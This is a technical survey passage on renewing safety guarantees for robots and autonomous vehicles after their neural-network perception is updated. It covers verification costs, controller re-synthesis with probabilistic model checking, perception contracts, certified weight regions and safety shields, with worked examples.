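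Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, calculate when this saves time. If a network has L layers of equal cost, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the questions match it, then the share of time saved is

ρ(L − k)/L − overhead,

where the overhead is the time spent making and checking templates. Take a network with seven layers, a template at layer 3 and an overhead of 10%. If 60% of the questions match, the verifier saves 24% of its time. If only 15% match, the overhead exceeds the saving and the verifier becomes slower.

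The match rate depends on which ReLU units each question leaves undecided. A template must leave undecided every unit that is undecided in any question it covers, so if these units differ between questions, a template broad enough to cover them all may be too loose to prove. Das and colleagues found that this varied widely between networks and training methods. Their program, FastCert, first tries a small sample of questions and skips templates if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

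### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition offers the broadest comparison of network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, when α,β-CROWN won. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's benchmarks, which range from the small ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

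Inclusion in the competition shows that tools can try to verify a property of such a network, but not that they can prove the properties a particular robot needs. Each benchmark's proposer chooses its properties, and a tool may time out on any of them.

The time limit for all the questions in one benchmark is six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 questions. Most teams ran their tools on a cloud computer with one graphics processor. At 3.6 minutes per image, checking robustness around 1,000 test images would take up to 60 hours on one machine. A speedup of 2.4 times would reduce this to 25 hours, but any image on which the verifier timed out would still have no certificate.

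IVAN's speedup might be smaller with a current verifier. Ugare and colleagues compared it with software that ran on CPUs and often needed only a few hundred bounding steps. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. Skipping a few hundred would therefore save it little time. Reusing the tree would matter more for properties that need far larger searches.

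Even small networks can be hard to verify when the property being checked is demanding. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe distance around each image, to within 0.001, on a fully connected digit classifier. Their verifier settled only 185 of 1,000 images before the time limit, and 160 without the learned conflicts. Proving robustness at a single fixed distance is easier, and an engineer who needs only that has no reason to run the full search.

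A completed proof also depends on the computer's arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds at every step. An input near the boundary of a property can satisfy it in one program and violate it in another. The 2026 competition therefore specified the software used to check reported violations, and separately classed those that held only within a tolerance of 0.0001. An engineer can allow for rounding by requiring the proved bound to exceed zero by a small margin.

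VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for stating properties, may make updates easier to check because, unlike the previous version, it allows a property to refer to more than one network. An engineer could use it to ask whether the old and new networks ever predict different classes within a given region. However, this may be harder to answer than a question about the new network alone, because it involves the units of both networks.

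For a large vision network, faster verification solves only part of the problem. Verification requires a precisely defined region of inputs, and nobody can define "a vehicle on a collision course" in pixels. Engineers can specify small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph, but a robot's camera will produce images unlike any photograph in the test set. Wei and Liu suggest checking robustness around each new image as it arrives. Their fastest check of an image classifier took 7.8 seconds, far too long for a camera that takes several pictures a second.

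After updating a large camera network, engineers therefore usually have to base the system's guarantee on measured error rates. They can still prove a narrower property if they leave the image-processing layers unchanged and verify only the later ones, as Cheng and Yan did with their small vehicle. They can also give the safety-critical decision to a small network that receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed. A verifier can then check the small network over the full range of those numbers, but the engineers still have to measure how accurately the camera network produces them.

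## Re-synthesising the controller and what it costs

Renewing the evidence about the network doesn't change the controller parameters, which were computed for the old network. The engineers must check whether the old controller still meets the requirements and, if it doesn't, compute a new one. The work can range from one run of the model checker to writing a new Markov model, so they should start with the steps that take the least work.

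### From a single check to a new model

The step that takes the least computation is to put the new error rates into the existing Markov chain, keep the old controller parameters and run the model checker once. If every requirement holds at the cautious end of the confidence intervals, the engineers can keep the controller and renew the guarantee with the new figures.

If a requirement fails, they can search near the old parameters, for example by making the robot wait slightly more often. A controller from this small search has the same guarantee as one from a full search, although it may not be the best available.

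If no nearby candidate works, the engineers run the full synthesis. Fan and Lin's system runs it after every retraining that produces an accurate enough network, without testing the old parameters first.

If the network's classes change, these shortcuts no longer work, and the engineers have to rebuild the Markov model before running the full synthesis. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that someone familiar with probabilistic model checking can write a perfect-perception model of a small or medium-sized system within a few hours.

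Preparing a model for EvoChecker, the evolutionary search program used for the driver-monitoring system, can take further manual work. *QANAD* (2024), a framework for analysing systems drawn as activity diagrams, requires an engineer to identify the adjustable parameters, insert them into the model and select the properties to optimise. The framework's developers expect that software could do all of this. An engineer doesn't need to repeat these steps after an update that changes only the error rates.

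If the full search finds no controller that meets the requirements, the engineers should reject the update.

### The one-waypoint robot

The retrained network in the one-waypoint example detects 55% of collision courses and recognises 95% of harmless encounters. With the old controller, which waits only after alarms, the probability of a collision-free trip is 0.895, so keeping that controller, the option that takes the least work, fails.

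The old controller already waits after every alarm, so the only way to make it more cautious is to have it sometimes wait after a "no collision course" prediction too. The table shows the effect, first with the measured detection rate and then with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (53.7%). The expected times use the measured rates.

| Network | When the robot waits | No collision, measured rate | No collision, lower limit | Expected time |
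|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | After alarms | 0.895 | 0.893 | 11.0 |
| New | After alarms and 20% of "no collision course" predictions | 0.901 | 0.8985 | 12.1 |
| New | After alarms and 30% of "no collision course" predictions | 0.905 | 0.902 | 12.7 |
| Old | After alarms | 0.972 | 0.970 | 12.3 |

Waiting after 20% of these predictions appears to restore the guarantee, but the probability falls below 0.9 at the lower limit. Waiting after 30% meets the requirement at both rates. The probability is still 0.902 if the engineers also use a lower limit for the recognition of harmless encounters and widen both intervals so that they hold simultaneously.

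With the more cautious controller, the expected number of waits per trip rises from 0.16 to 0.51. Each wait takes 5 time units, so the average trip takes about 1.7 units longer. A robot that travels continuously would complete about 13% fewer trips per hour.

A larger test could recover some of this time. If the true detection rate is 55%, testing on about 31,000 collision courses instead of 5,621 would narrow the interval enough that the controller could wait after only 20% of "no collision course" predictions. That would save about 0.7 units per trip, which the engineers can weigh against the cost of the extra test data.

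### Rejecting an update

Re-synthesis has restored the guarantee, but there is still good reason to reject the update. As the last row of the table shows, the robot is both safer and slightly faster with the old network and controller than with the new network and its new controller. The new network has no advantage even if the engineers care mainly about speed. With the old network, a robot that waits after only 70% of alarms avoids a collision with probability 0.906 and has an expected time of 11.6. A fair comparison therefore pairs each network with its own best controller and uses error rates measured on the same recent data.

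If time doesn't matter, there is always a controller that meets this robot's safety requirement, because the robot can wait to leave until no vehicle is near. In the model, this rule prevents every collision, but the average trip takes 30 time units.

A time limit can make the requirements impossible to meet. Fan and Lin require a safety probability of at least 0.9 and an expected time of at most 15. After the surroundings change in their example, the network detects only 7.7% of collision courses and raises false alarms in 16.7% of harmless encounters. With the travel and waiting times used above, reaching a safety probability of 0.9 with this network would take at least 17.4 units.

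The safest grid controller that stays within 15 units drives on after every alarm and waits after 70% of "no collision course" predictions, which gives a safety probability of 0.864. This strange behaviour works because the network raises alarms more often for harmless vehicles than for dangerous ones, so an alarm is evidence that the vehicle is harmless. A search near the old parameters would not have found this controller.

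A suitable controller may exist even if the search fails, because neither a grid nor an evolutionary search covers every candidate. The engineers can try a finer grid before they give up, especially if the best candidate narrowly misses a requirement.

When an update is rejected, the robot also needs something to run in the meantime. If a retrained network is not accurate enough, Fan and Lin's system keeps the old network and parameters, even though its monitor has just detected that they no longer perform well enough. Until a better network is ready, it would be safer for the robot to wait whenever a vehicle is near. This rule doesn't use the collision predictions, so a bad update cannot affect it, but the robot must still detect the vehicle.

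### How the search grows

The number of candidate controllers depends on how many responses synthesis has to set. The robot needs a waiting probability for each of two predictions. In steps of 0.1, each probability has 11 possible values, so there are 11², or 121, controllers. Adding a run-time check doubles the responses to four and raises the number of controllers to 11⁴, or 14,641. The driver-monitoring system has three predictions and eight combinations of alerts.

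In the table, a robot controller counts as "near" the old one if each of its waiting probabilities is within 0.3 of the old value, which was 0 or 1. A controller for the driver system counts as near if it changes at most one response. The counts include the old controller.

| System | Run-time checks | Near the old controller | All controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | None | 16 | 121 |
| Robot | One | 256 | 14,641 |
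| Robot | Two | 65,536 | 214 million |
| Driver monitoring | None | 22 | 512 |
| Driver monitoring | One | 43 | 262,144 |
| Driver monitoring | Two | 85 | 69 billion |

Calinescu and colleagues write that the design space grows linearly with the number of classes and exponentially with the number of checks. That is how the number of responses to set grows. The number of controllers grows much faster, because each additional response multiplies it by 11 for the robot and by 8 for the driver system.

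They report that synthesis for the robot took under an hour on an ordinary laptop, whichever checks they used. For one check, the laptop must have tested at least four candidates a second. For two checks, it would have had to test almost 60,000 a second to cover the whole grid, which is implausible if it ran PRISM separately for each candidate. Even at 100 a second, the search would take 25 days. They presumably used a coarser grid or some other shortcut for that case.

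For the driver system, EvoChecker's five-hour runs used five processors. If a run used its full allowance of 200,000 candidates, it tested about 11 per second. At that rate, testing all 512 controllers that have no run-time check would take less than a minute. Testing all 262,144 that have one check would take about six and a half hours, only about 30% longer than the evolutionary search, and would be certain to find the best controllers. With two checks, 200,000 candidates are about one in 340,000 of the total, so exhaustive search is impractical.

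Adding a class has a similar effect. If the engineers added "asleep" to the driver system and kept one check, an exhaustive search of the 17 million controllers would take more than two weeks at the same rate.

Run-time checks also add delay. Calinescu and colleagues measured 0.2 milliseconds per prediction for the confidence check alone and up to 110 milliseconds for both checks together. They consider even the longer delay acceptable for driver monitoring, since the relevant United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

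### What weekly updates would cost

Calinescu and colleagues find these synthesis times acceptable because they regard synthesis as "a one-off, development-time activity". A team that updates its network every week would repeat it 52 times a year. That would take at most 52 hours on a laptop for the robot, and 260 hours on the cluster, or 1,300 processor-hours, for the driver system. Each five-hour synthesis for the driver system takes only 3% of a week, so weekly updates remain practical even if several candidate networks need synthesis before one is good enough.

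The delay matters more for a robot that repairs itself in service. Fan and Lin's monitor checks the robot at intervals of 1,250, presumably counted in moves, which is just over four hours at about 12 seconds per move. If synthesis took an hour, the robot would run on outdated parameters for about a quarter of that time. If it took five hours, it would not finish before the next check. Fan and Lin do not say how long their synthesis takes.

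The human work is harder to automate, because an engineer has to choose one of the controllers that DeepDECS produces after each update. Fan and Lin avoid this by deciding in advance to use the safest controller with an expected time of at most 15. The choice of rule makes a large difference. For the retrained network in the table, under their rule, the robot would wait after half of all "no collision course" predictions, with a safety probability of 0.915 and an expected time of 14.6. Choosing the fastest controller whose safety probability is above 0.9 at the lower limit would mean waiting after only 30% of those predictions, and would save almost two time units per trip.

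Automatic synthesis also needs trustworthy error rates. Fan and Lin's system records inputs that the old network misclassified and adds some of them to the data on which it measures the new network. These inputs are then more common in the data than in operation, so the new controller may meet the requirements only under error rates that the robot will never experience. Engineers could avoid this by drawing the test data at random from all recent encounters.

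The engineers may also want to test the new pair on a robot or in a simulator, mainly to catch mistakes in the model or the software. If the predicted probability of a collision-free trip is 0.905, 500 test trips would measure it to within about 2.6 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a serious mistake, and would take one robot less than two hours. Measuring it to within half a point would take about 13,000 trips and almost two days of continuous driving. Repeating the longer test every week would take far longer than the synthesis.

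### Solving the Markov model once

Much of the computation is repeated, because the model checker solves a chain with the same structure for every candidate and every update. Parametric model checking solves the chain once, with the probabilities left as symbols. This produces a formula, usually one polynomial divided by another, and the engineers can substitute new probabilities into it.

The one-waypoint model is small enough to show this. Let d be the share of collision courses the network detects and r the share of harmless encounters it recognises. Let q be the probability of waiting after a "no collision course" prediction, for a robot that always waits after an alarm. Then

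P(collision) = 0.2(1 − d)(1 − q) / [0.2 + (1 − q)(0.2(1 − d) + 0.6r)].

Setting this to at most 0.1 and solving for q gives

q ≥ 1 − 1 / (9(1 − d) − 3r).

If 9(1 − d) − 3r is 1 or less, the robot never needs to wait after a "no collision course" prediction. For the retrained network at its lower limit, d is 0.537 and r is 0.95, so q must be at least 0.241. The grid search had to round this up to 0.3. Using the exact value reduces the expected time from 12.7 to 12.3 but leaves no margin for uncertainty in r. For the next network, the engineers only have to substitute its two error rates.

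Adding a run-time check makes the formula longer, but evaluating each candidate controller still takes only a few multiplications and a division. With this formula, a laptop could evaluate the 214 million two-check robot controllers in minutes.

Formulas can become enormous when a model has many states and symbols. The requirements for the driver system are especially hard to express as formulas because they concern the total risk and nuisance over 45 minutes. With an observation every four seconds, the model passes through 675 rounds of observation and response, so an exact formula could contain products of hundreds of probabilities. Ordinary numerical model checking avoids this by carrying numbers from one round to the next. *QANAD* includes both approaches, with parametric model checking followed by a search with EvoChecker.

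A formula is valid only for the model that produced it. If an update adds a class or changes what the robot does while waiting, the engineers have to derive the formula again.

### Reusing results for unchanged parts

*Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes how a model checker can reuse its earlier results when a system changes while running. One example is a network in which devices join and choose their own addresses. The probability that two devices choose the same address depends on the number of devices, so the model changes whenever another joins. The method updates the model instead of rebuilding it, then recalculates only what the change affects.

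The method divides the states into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. Once the system leaves a component, it cannot return. Suppose a robot's modelled route has ten waypoints. The states in which the robot looks, waits and looks again at one waypoint form a component, and the robot then moves on to the next. If conditions change only at waypoint 3, the probability of completing the route safely from waypoint 4 onwards stays the same. The model checker solves waypoint 3 again and uses the result to update waypoints 2 and 1.

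This works best for local changes. A new perception model usually changes the error rates at every waypoint, so the model checker has to recalculate every component, though it can still keep the structure of the model.

The method has another limitation for synthesis. It applies to Markov decision processes, which are models that leave some choices open, and an ordinary solution may base those choices on the full state, including whether the vehicle is really on a collision course. The robot's controller does not know this. Some models hide the true state from the controller, but Calinescu and colleagues decided against them because current model checkers cannot handle their combinations of requirements. Incremental checking is therefore more useful for testing a controller than for finding one.

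Watson and colleagues divide the model by environmental condition instead. For a period in one condition, such as taxiing in bright light for a fixed number of steps, they compute a summary with two parts. A vector b gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of finishing in each of the other states. Two consecutive periods with summaries (A₁, b₁) and (A₂, b₂) combine into

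(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

The second part adds the chance of an error in the first period to the chance of having no error in the first period and then one in the second.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the aircraft's position at the end of one period has no effect on the next. The error probability is 1% for a bright period and 5% for a dark one, so the chance of no error over the sequence bright, dark, bright is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 93.1%. If an update halves the error probability for dark periods to 2.5% and doesn't change it for bright ones, the engineers recompute only the dark summary, and the chance of no error rises to 95.6%.

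Even an update that changes the error rates in both conditions requires only two new summaries, however many periods the journey contains. This saves the most computation on long journeys through a few recurring conditions. Watson and colleagues use the method to verify a system with a given controller, so it reduces the computation needed to test the old controller. But during synthesis, every new candidate controller would need its own summaries.

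### Starting from the old controllers

When there are too many controllers to search exhaustively, engineers can give an evolutionary search a better starting point. For the driver system, EvoChecker used a population of 1,000 controllers, so 200,000 evaluations allow about 200 generations. In each generation, EvoChecker keeps the candidates with the best trade-offs and combines or alters them to make new ones.

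After an update, the old Pareto-optimal controllers can form part of the first generation. They remain valid candidates as long as the classes, run-time checks and alerts stay the same, but the program must re-evaluate them with the new error rates. If the update was small, some will probably already be close to the best. The remaining members should be random, so that the search can also find quite different controllers, such as the one that treats alarms as a sign of safety.

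Gerasimou, Calinescu and Tamburrelli present EvoChecker as a tool for designing a system and reconfiguring it while it runs, and evaluated it on variants of three software systems. According to Calinescu and colleagues, it has found close approximations to the best trade-offs among more than 10⁸⁶ combinations of parameters. This suggests that the search can handle many more classes and checks, though finding enough test data to measure their error rates may be harder.

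### Repairing a barrier certificate

A system whose guarantee relies on a barrier certificate has no error rates to update. If the certificate fails, the usual remedy is to train a new control policy and certificate together. Lv and colleagues instead repair the existing policy and certificate in one part of the state space after a new obstacle appears.

Their method draws a box around the obstacle and leaves the old policy and certificate in force outside it. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice its width on each side, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 metres along an aisle would have a box from 0 to 5 metres. Inside the box, the method tries three repairs in order of cost:

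1. It keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of the network that represents the certificate. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
2. It also adjusts the policy inside the box, using the amount by which the certificate's conditions fail to decide how to change it.
3. It trains a new policy and certificate for the box alone.

The linear program checks the conditions at a finite grid of points. To cover the states between the points, it requires each condition to hold with a margin that depends on how fast the functions involved can change. A final step confirms that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system enters or leaves the box.

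Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control problems, adding five obstacles to each in turn. It succeeded in all 20 cases.

| Repair that succeeded | Cases | Total time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of the certificate | 15 | 11 to 86 seconds |
| Certificate and local policy | 3 | 50 to 68 seconds |
| Local retraining | 2 | 322 and 932 seconds |

Later repairs usually took less computation because the method started from the certificate it had made for the previous obstacle. In two of the problems, starting from the original certificate each time never worked without local retraining.

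The paper's main result is that repair was on average 17.3 times faster than retraining the complete system. This average covers only three cases, because global retraining did not succeed within its two-hour limit in the other 17. The three speedups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times, and total retraining time across these cases was about 9 times total repair time. Local repair's success in the 17 cases where retraining failed is more impressive than the speedup.

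The repaired policies also earned less reward, which measures how well the system does its task. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original policy. Some loss is inevitable when a system has to avoid more obstacles, so the repair method may not be responsible for all of it.

The size of the box also affects whether a repair succeeds and how long it takes. For the third obstacle in each problem, a box built with 60% of the default margin was too small for any repair to succeed. With 140% of the default margin, the two easier problems took more than 90 seconds instead of about 10, and the other two needed local retraining. An engineer may therefore have to try several sizes.

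This method repairs a guarantee after the obstacles change, but it does not cover a new perception model because its controller receives the true state. However, Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe areas when a bound on the uncertainty is available. If an update increased the largest possible position error from 20 to 30 centimetres, engineers could extend every obstacle by another 10 centimetres on each side.

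But that would change the area around every obstacle at once, so the repair would no longer be local. The method also requires the old obstacles to lie outside the box it repairs, which is impossible if the new unsafe area is a strip around an old obstacle. The engineers would need to adapt the method or retrain the policy and certificate. They would also need a proven limit on the new network's position error, which a confusion matrix does not provide.

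## Designing the system so that an update stays within the guarantee

Engineers can avoid re-synthesising the controller after most updates if they decide in advance which networks it has to work with. They can prove the controller safe for every network whose errors stay within a limit, or restrict updates so that the new weights stay in a region they have already certified. They can also put a filter between perception and action that blocks any action that might be dangerous. Each method either makes the system more cautious or rules out some useful updates.

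### A limit on error rates

A perception contract is a stated limit on perception errors under which engineers have proved the rest of the system safe. The condition found earlier for the one-waypoint robot's original controller, a₁ ≤ (1 + 3a₂)/9, is an example. Written in terms of the share of collision courses the network detects (d = 1 − a₁) and the share of harmless encounters it recognises (r = a₂), it becomes

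d + r/3 ≥ 8/9, or about 0.889.

The old network scores 1.164 and passes easily. The retrained network, which detects only 55% of collision courses, scores 0.867 and fails. For a system this small, the contract saves little computation, because one run of the model checker gives the same answer. The contract is more useful to the people training the network, who know the target before they start and can check it without a model of the robot.

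Under the contract, a gain of one percentage point in detecting collision courses also offsets a loss of three in recognising harmless encounters. But the contract covers only safety, so a time requirement needs its own limit. A network that detects 89% of collision courses would pass even if it raised an alarm at every harmless encounter, and the average trip would then take almost 28 time units instead of 12.3. Recognising half of all harmless encounters is enough to stay within the 15 units that Fan and Lin allow, whatever the network's detection rate.

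When the controller also uses run-time checks, the same inequality holds if d is the share of collision courses on which the robot waits for any reason and r is the share of harmless encounters in which it proceeds.

After each update, engineers still have to measure the two rates on fresh data, and they need more data the closer the network is to the limit. For a network as good as the old one, 50 encounters of each kind would usually be enough to confirm the contract with 95% confidence. Confirming it for the network that detects 58% of collision courses, which scores 0.897, would take the 15,500 collision courses calculated earlier.

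### How wide the limit should be

Engineers can choose a more cautious controller to make the limit easier to meet. If the robot also waits after a share q of "no collision course" predictions, rearranging the earlier formula for q gives the contract

d + r/3 ≥ 1 − 1 / [9(1 − q)].

The table shows the drawback of this while the old network is still in use. The last two columns show whether the controller would work with the retrained network (0.867) and with Fan and Lin's network after its surroundings changed (0.355).

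| Waits after "no collision course" | Lowest permitted d + r/3 | Expected time, old network | Retrained network | Network in changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.889 | 12.3 | Fails | Fails |
| 30% of the time | 0.841 | 14.3 | Passes | Fails |
| 50% of the time | 0.778 | 16.3 | Passes | Fails |
| 83% of the time | 0.346 | 22.7 | Passes | Passes |

Preparing for the retrained network makes every trip 16% longer, including those before the update. Preparing for the drastic change almost doubles trip time. It makes more sense to choose a limit that covers ordinary updates and to re-synthesise the controller after a larger change.

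The limit can also be set to allow large errors only where they do no harm. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) start with any controller and search for simulated runs in which it fails. They use the perception errors from those runs to build a simple model that assigns a set of possible outputs to each state, synthesise a controller for that model, and search again. They stop when the search finds no failure within a fixed number of attempts. The model concentrates on errors that lead to failures, so the controller doesn't have to guard against every mistake. Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on simulated lane-keeping and automatic braking. Finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, and engineers would have to repeat the search with the new network after an update.

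In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use an interval for each error rate as the limit. They verify the system once for the worst case within the intervals, then collect fresh data and calculate the probability that the true rates still lie inside them. They designed the method for a change of environment and tested it on simulations, including one of a car that has to climb a hill. The same calculation could also be used for a new network.

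For example, suppose the engineers verify the waypoint robot for detection rates of at least 85% and recognition rates of at least 70%. At these rates or better, the probability of a collision-free trip is at least 0.954. A new network then detects 440 of 500 collision courses, and its recognition rate on harmless encounters is clearly above 70%. If every detection rate was equally plausible before the test, there is a 97% probability that the true rate is at least 85%. If the network had detected only 420, the probability would be 25%.

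A graded answer like this is more informative than a pass or fail. But setting separate limits on each rate can rule out a safe network. For example, a network that detects 84% of collision courses and recognises 95% of harmless encounters is outside the intervals, although its score of 1.157 is above the 0.889 required for the controller.

### Limits on individual readings

A contract can also limit the error in every single reading, which leads to a guarantee without probabilities. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define such a contract as a function M that assigns a set of permitted outputs to each true state. It has to satisfy two conditions:

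- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the network's output is in the permitted set.
- Correctness: whichever permitted output the controller receives, its action keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states.

Suppose a car stays in its lane whenever its estimated position is within 30 centimetres of its true position. The permitted set then contains every estimate within that distance. Correctness depends only on the controller and the dynamics, so an update to the network cannot affect it, and the engineers need to check only conformance.

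Conformance is hard to establish because the new network must stay within the limit on every image the camera might produce. Miao and colleagues note that earlier work on these contracts validated it only on data. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent test images without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that the network exceeds the limit on fewer than about one image in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a camera that takes 600 pictures a minute would have a 45% chance of at least one violation each minute, assuming independent errors. A single violation may not cause a crash, but the proof would no longer rule out a crash.

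Miao and colleagues also use the contract in reverse while the system is running. For each output, they estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. If the car ahead might be 18 to 25 metres away, the controller acts as if it were 18 metres away. In simulations of one car following another in various weather conditions, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and increased completion time by 2.8% on average. They suggest that the remaining 12 violations occurred because the estimated sets did not fully cover the perception errors. The sets come from a second neural network trained on the outputs of the first, so an update would mean retraining and retesting both networks.

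### Generating the assumption automatically

For a larger system, engineers may not be able to derive the limit by hand. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute it from a model of the controller and dynamics, without analysing any network. They first check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct, which exposes faults in the controller that no network could fix. Then they allow the network to return any estimate at any time, and mark every unsafe state as an error. Their algorithm works backwards from the errors to find which estimates would make one unavoidable in each situation, and forbids those estimates there.

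The result is called the weakest assumption because it rules out only the sequences of network outputs that would make the modelled system unsafe. The modelled system stays safe if and only if the network's sequence of outputs satisfies the assumption.

The case study is TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it. With three bands for position and three for heading, there are nine possible estimates. The model of the controller and dynamics then has 99 states and the assumption has 7 states, and computing the assumption took less than a tenth of a second. With 101 position bands, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

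The assumption permits errors that don't affect safety. When the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right, the only safe command is to turn left. Three of the nine estimates lead to that command, so the network may return any of them. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues' error rates for one version of the network, that version gets both position and heading right in this situation only 31% of the time, but returns an acceptable estimate 74% of the time. An update could therefore make the network less accurate without making the aircraft less safe, or the reverse.

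By the same figures, this network breaks the assumption about a quarter of the time in that situation, so the guarantee cannot rest on the network alone. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a network and camera satisfy the assumption in all conditions. They propose a monitor that checks each estimate against the assumption and aborts the operation before an estimate that violates it can cause harm. Because the true position is unknown during operation, the monitor uses a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system always satisfies both safety requirements.

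This guarantee suits a team that updates its network often, because neither the assumption nor the monitor depends on the weights. A worse network would make the aircraft stop more often but would not take it off the taxiway. The engineers would still have to measure how often it stops. The probability of a stop approached 1 as the journey grew longer for both versions tested, although it rose more slowly for the more accurate one.

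However, the monitor depends on an accurate model of the dynamics. In this model, the aircraft starts from a known position and responds exactly to every command. The seven states of the assumption correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach, so the monitor in effect calculates the aircraft's position from the commands it has received. A gust of wind or a slipping wheel would make that position wrong, and the proof does not cover such errors.

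### Keeping the new weights in a certified region

A contract leaves open whether the next network will meet it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the update so that it has to. They define a locally invariant domain, which is a connected region T of possible weights that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here φ measures how badly a network with weights θ′ does on an input x whose correct answer is y, and E is the average over the data the network has to handle. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a δ of 0.1 means every network in the region is at least 90% accurate.

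In practice, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Engineers can train the network on any data with any algorithm, then move each weight that is outside its limits back to the nearest one. For example, if a weight's limits are 0.40 and 0.46 and training changes it to 0.50, they set it to 0.46. If they later round the weights, they must check that the rounded values are still within the limits.

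To certify a box, the program has to bound the error of infinitely many networks at once. Like the interval networks of Wei and Liu, it calculates with ranges of weights instead of single values. For each test input, it finds the lowest score that any network in the box could give the correct class and the highest that any could give another class. The input counts as correct only if the first score is higher than the second. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

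A larger box permits more updates, so the program searches for the largest one that still meets the limit. It alternates between adjusting the box's intervals and adjusting a penalty for exceeding the permitted error. The largest box is not always the most useful, because the program can enlarge the box by widening intervals for weights that hardly affect the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that smaller boxes from early in the search often left more room for learning, so they save several and choose among them during training.

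The true average error is unknown, so the certificate needs a margin for the finite sample. With N independent examples and a permitted failure probability β, Hoeffding's inequality requires the measured bound to be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 1,000 examples and a β of 0.01, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. To certify 90% accuracy, the program must find that the worst case in the box is at least 94.8% accurate on the sample. The inequality assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out data in their derivation, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and compute the region. Engineers should calculate the final certificate on separate data.

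Their experiments show how much the restriction can reduce accuracy. In one test, a small network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more without leaving its certified region. The table gives each method's best average accuracy on the new digits.

| How the program chose the region | Accuracy on the new digits |
|---|---|
| Largest region it could find | 20% |
| Some weights frozen, using data on the old digits | 39% |
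| Most weights frozen, using examples of the new digits | 73% |

The 73% came from freezing 82.5% of the weights and allowing larger changes to the rest, which mattered most for the new digits. To choose those weights, engineers need some idea of what the next update will be for. Even then, the results had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs.

Training on two such tasks took 43.2 seconds, compared with 16.1 for ordinary training. Computing the region took 12.9 of the 27 extra seconds. The rest, more than half, presumably came from training within the limits, although the paper attributes most of the overhead to computing the region.

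The method becomes less flexible as networks get deeper, because the ranges widen at every layer and the early layers may have almost no room to change. For colour photographs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the final part of the network. In their tests on hate speech and on product and social-media sentiment in several languages, they left large language models unchanged and updated a single layer that classifies the models' outputs.

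### From average accuracy to a safe system

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify average performance on a task. This is not enough for the waypoint robot, whose retrained network was more accurate but less safe. The engineers could instead use the perception contract as the specification, so that every network in the region must satisfy d + r/3 ≥ 0.889.

This would require separate bounds for collision courses and harmless encounters. With the robot's existing test set, the margin for sampling error at 95% confidence is about 0.016, so the worst network in the box would have to score at least 0.905 on the test data. The old network scores 1.164, which leaves plenty of room for a box around it, though the bounds might be too loose to use all of that room. If the controller relied on a run-time check, the bounds would also have to cover how often predictions pass the check.

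Such a region would make frequent updates much easier to approve. The certificate covers every network in the region at once, so engineers could release any number of them without the larger test sets that repeated testing normally requires.

The guarantee applies only to the kind of data used to compute the region. It ensures that an update doesn't spoil what the network could already do, but it doesn't limit errors under new conditions. If the engineers retrain the network because the warehouse has changed, they still have to measure its errors there. The box may even prevent the network from learning enough to meet the contract in the changed warehouse.

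### A shield between perception and action

A shield is a program that limits which actions the controller may choose. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* describes one that accounts for uncertain perception. The engineers first build a shield as though the true state were always known. For each state and action, a model checker computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking that action. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a chosen limit λ.

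During operation, conformal prediction supplies a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and the shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If the set for the waypoint robot contains both "collision course" and "no collision course", the robot has to wait. For an aircraft that might be on either edge of the taxiway, there may be no acceptable action. The paper calls this being stuck, and the system needs a fallback, such as stopping or calling a human operator.

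The paper proves a guarantee only for perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

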